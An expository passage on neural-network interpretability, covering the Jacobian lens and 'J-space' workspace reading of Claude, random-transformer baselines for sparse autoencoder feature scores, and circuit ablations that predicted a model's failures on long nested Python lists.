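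The researchers look for a similar division in a language model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens averages an internal activation's effect on the model's later outputs over many contexts. This gives the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it has not yet produced the words. The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it within a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

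This shortens an explanation in a different way from a circuit. A list of words is far shorter than a list of activations, and people can read it without training. But according to the theory, most of the processing takes place outside the workspace, so even a perfect account of the J-space would leave out most of what the network computes. It could show that a model has a concept available without showing how the model arrived at it.

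Averaging over contexts can also hide an effect. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on that word is zero. To measure how much behaviour the J-space accounts for, one could freeze everything outside it at average values and count how often the output stays the same, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits. Without such a measurement for a given behaviour, the words from the lens are a readable explanation with an unknown error, even if they look plausible.

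Others can at least check the tool. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights. It also notes that the findings neither show nor rule out that Claude has subjective experiences, which is a separate question from how well the findings explain Claude's outputs.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A readable explanation can be misleading even when it has a good score. Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder's features automatically by having a language model describe the text that activates each feature, then measuring how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. In many settings, the features scored similarly to those from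 trained transformers, and the autoencoders reconstructed the transformers' activations about equally well.

A unit in a tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone picks weights at random, and the unit's output is

$$[\,0.9L-0.4C-0.7R\,]$$

where L, C and R are the left, centre and right cells of an automaton and the brackets replace negative values with 0. The unit is active exactly when the left cell is 1 and the other two are not both 1. This is a clear and correct description of a unit that has learned nothing. In the same way, a random transformer still passes on information about its input, so some features may respond to particular words.

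A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that such descriptions are true but should not be treated as evidence of learning. The result also concerns average scores, which could be similar even if only the trained networks had features for abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient. They recommend always comparing them with a random network's scores, and measuring how abstract the features are.

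Another reply is that the better studies back up their descriptions with experiments on the model. When Gao and colleagues deleted the few units in a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, its performance on the task dropped severely. An untrained network can't do the task to begin with, so deleting units from it could not cause such a drop. Keeping only the circuit and deleting everything else gives weaker evidence, because a search through enough possible circuits might find one that works by luck.

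The most convincing test of an explanation is whether it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen. In one of the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had extracted the circuit from them.
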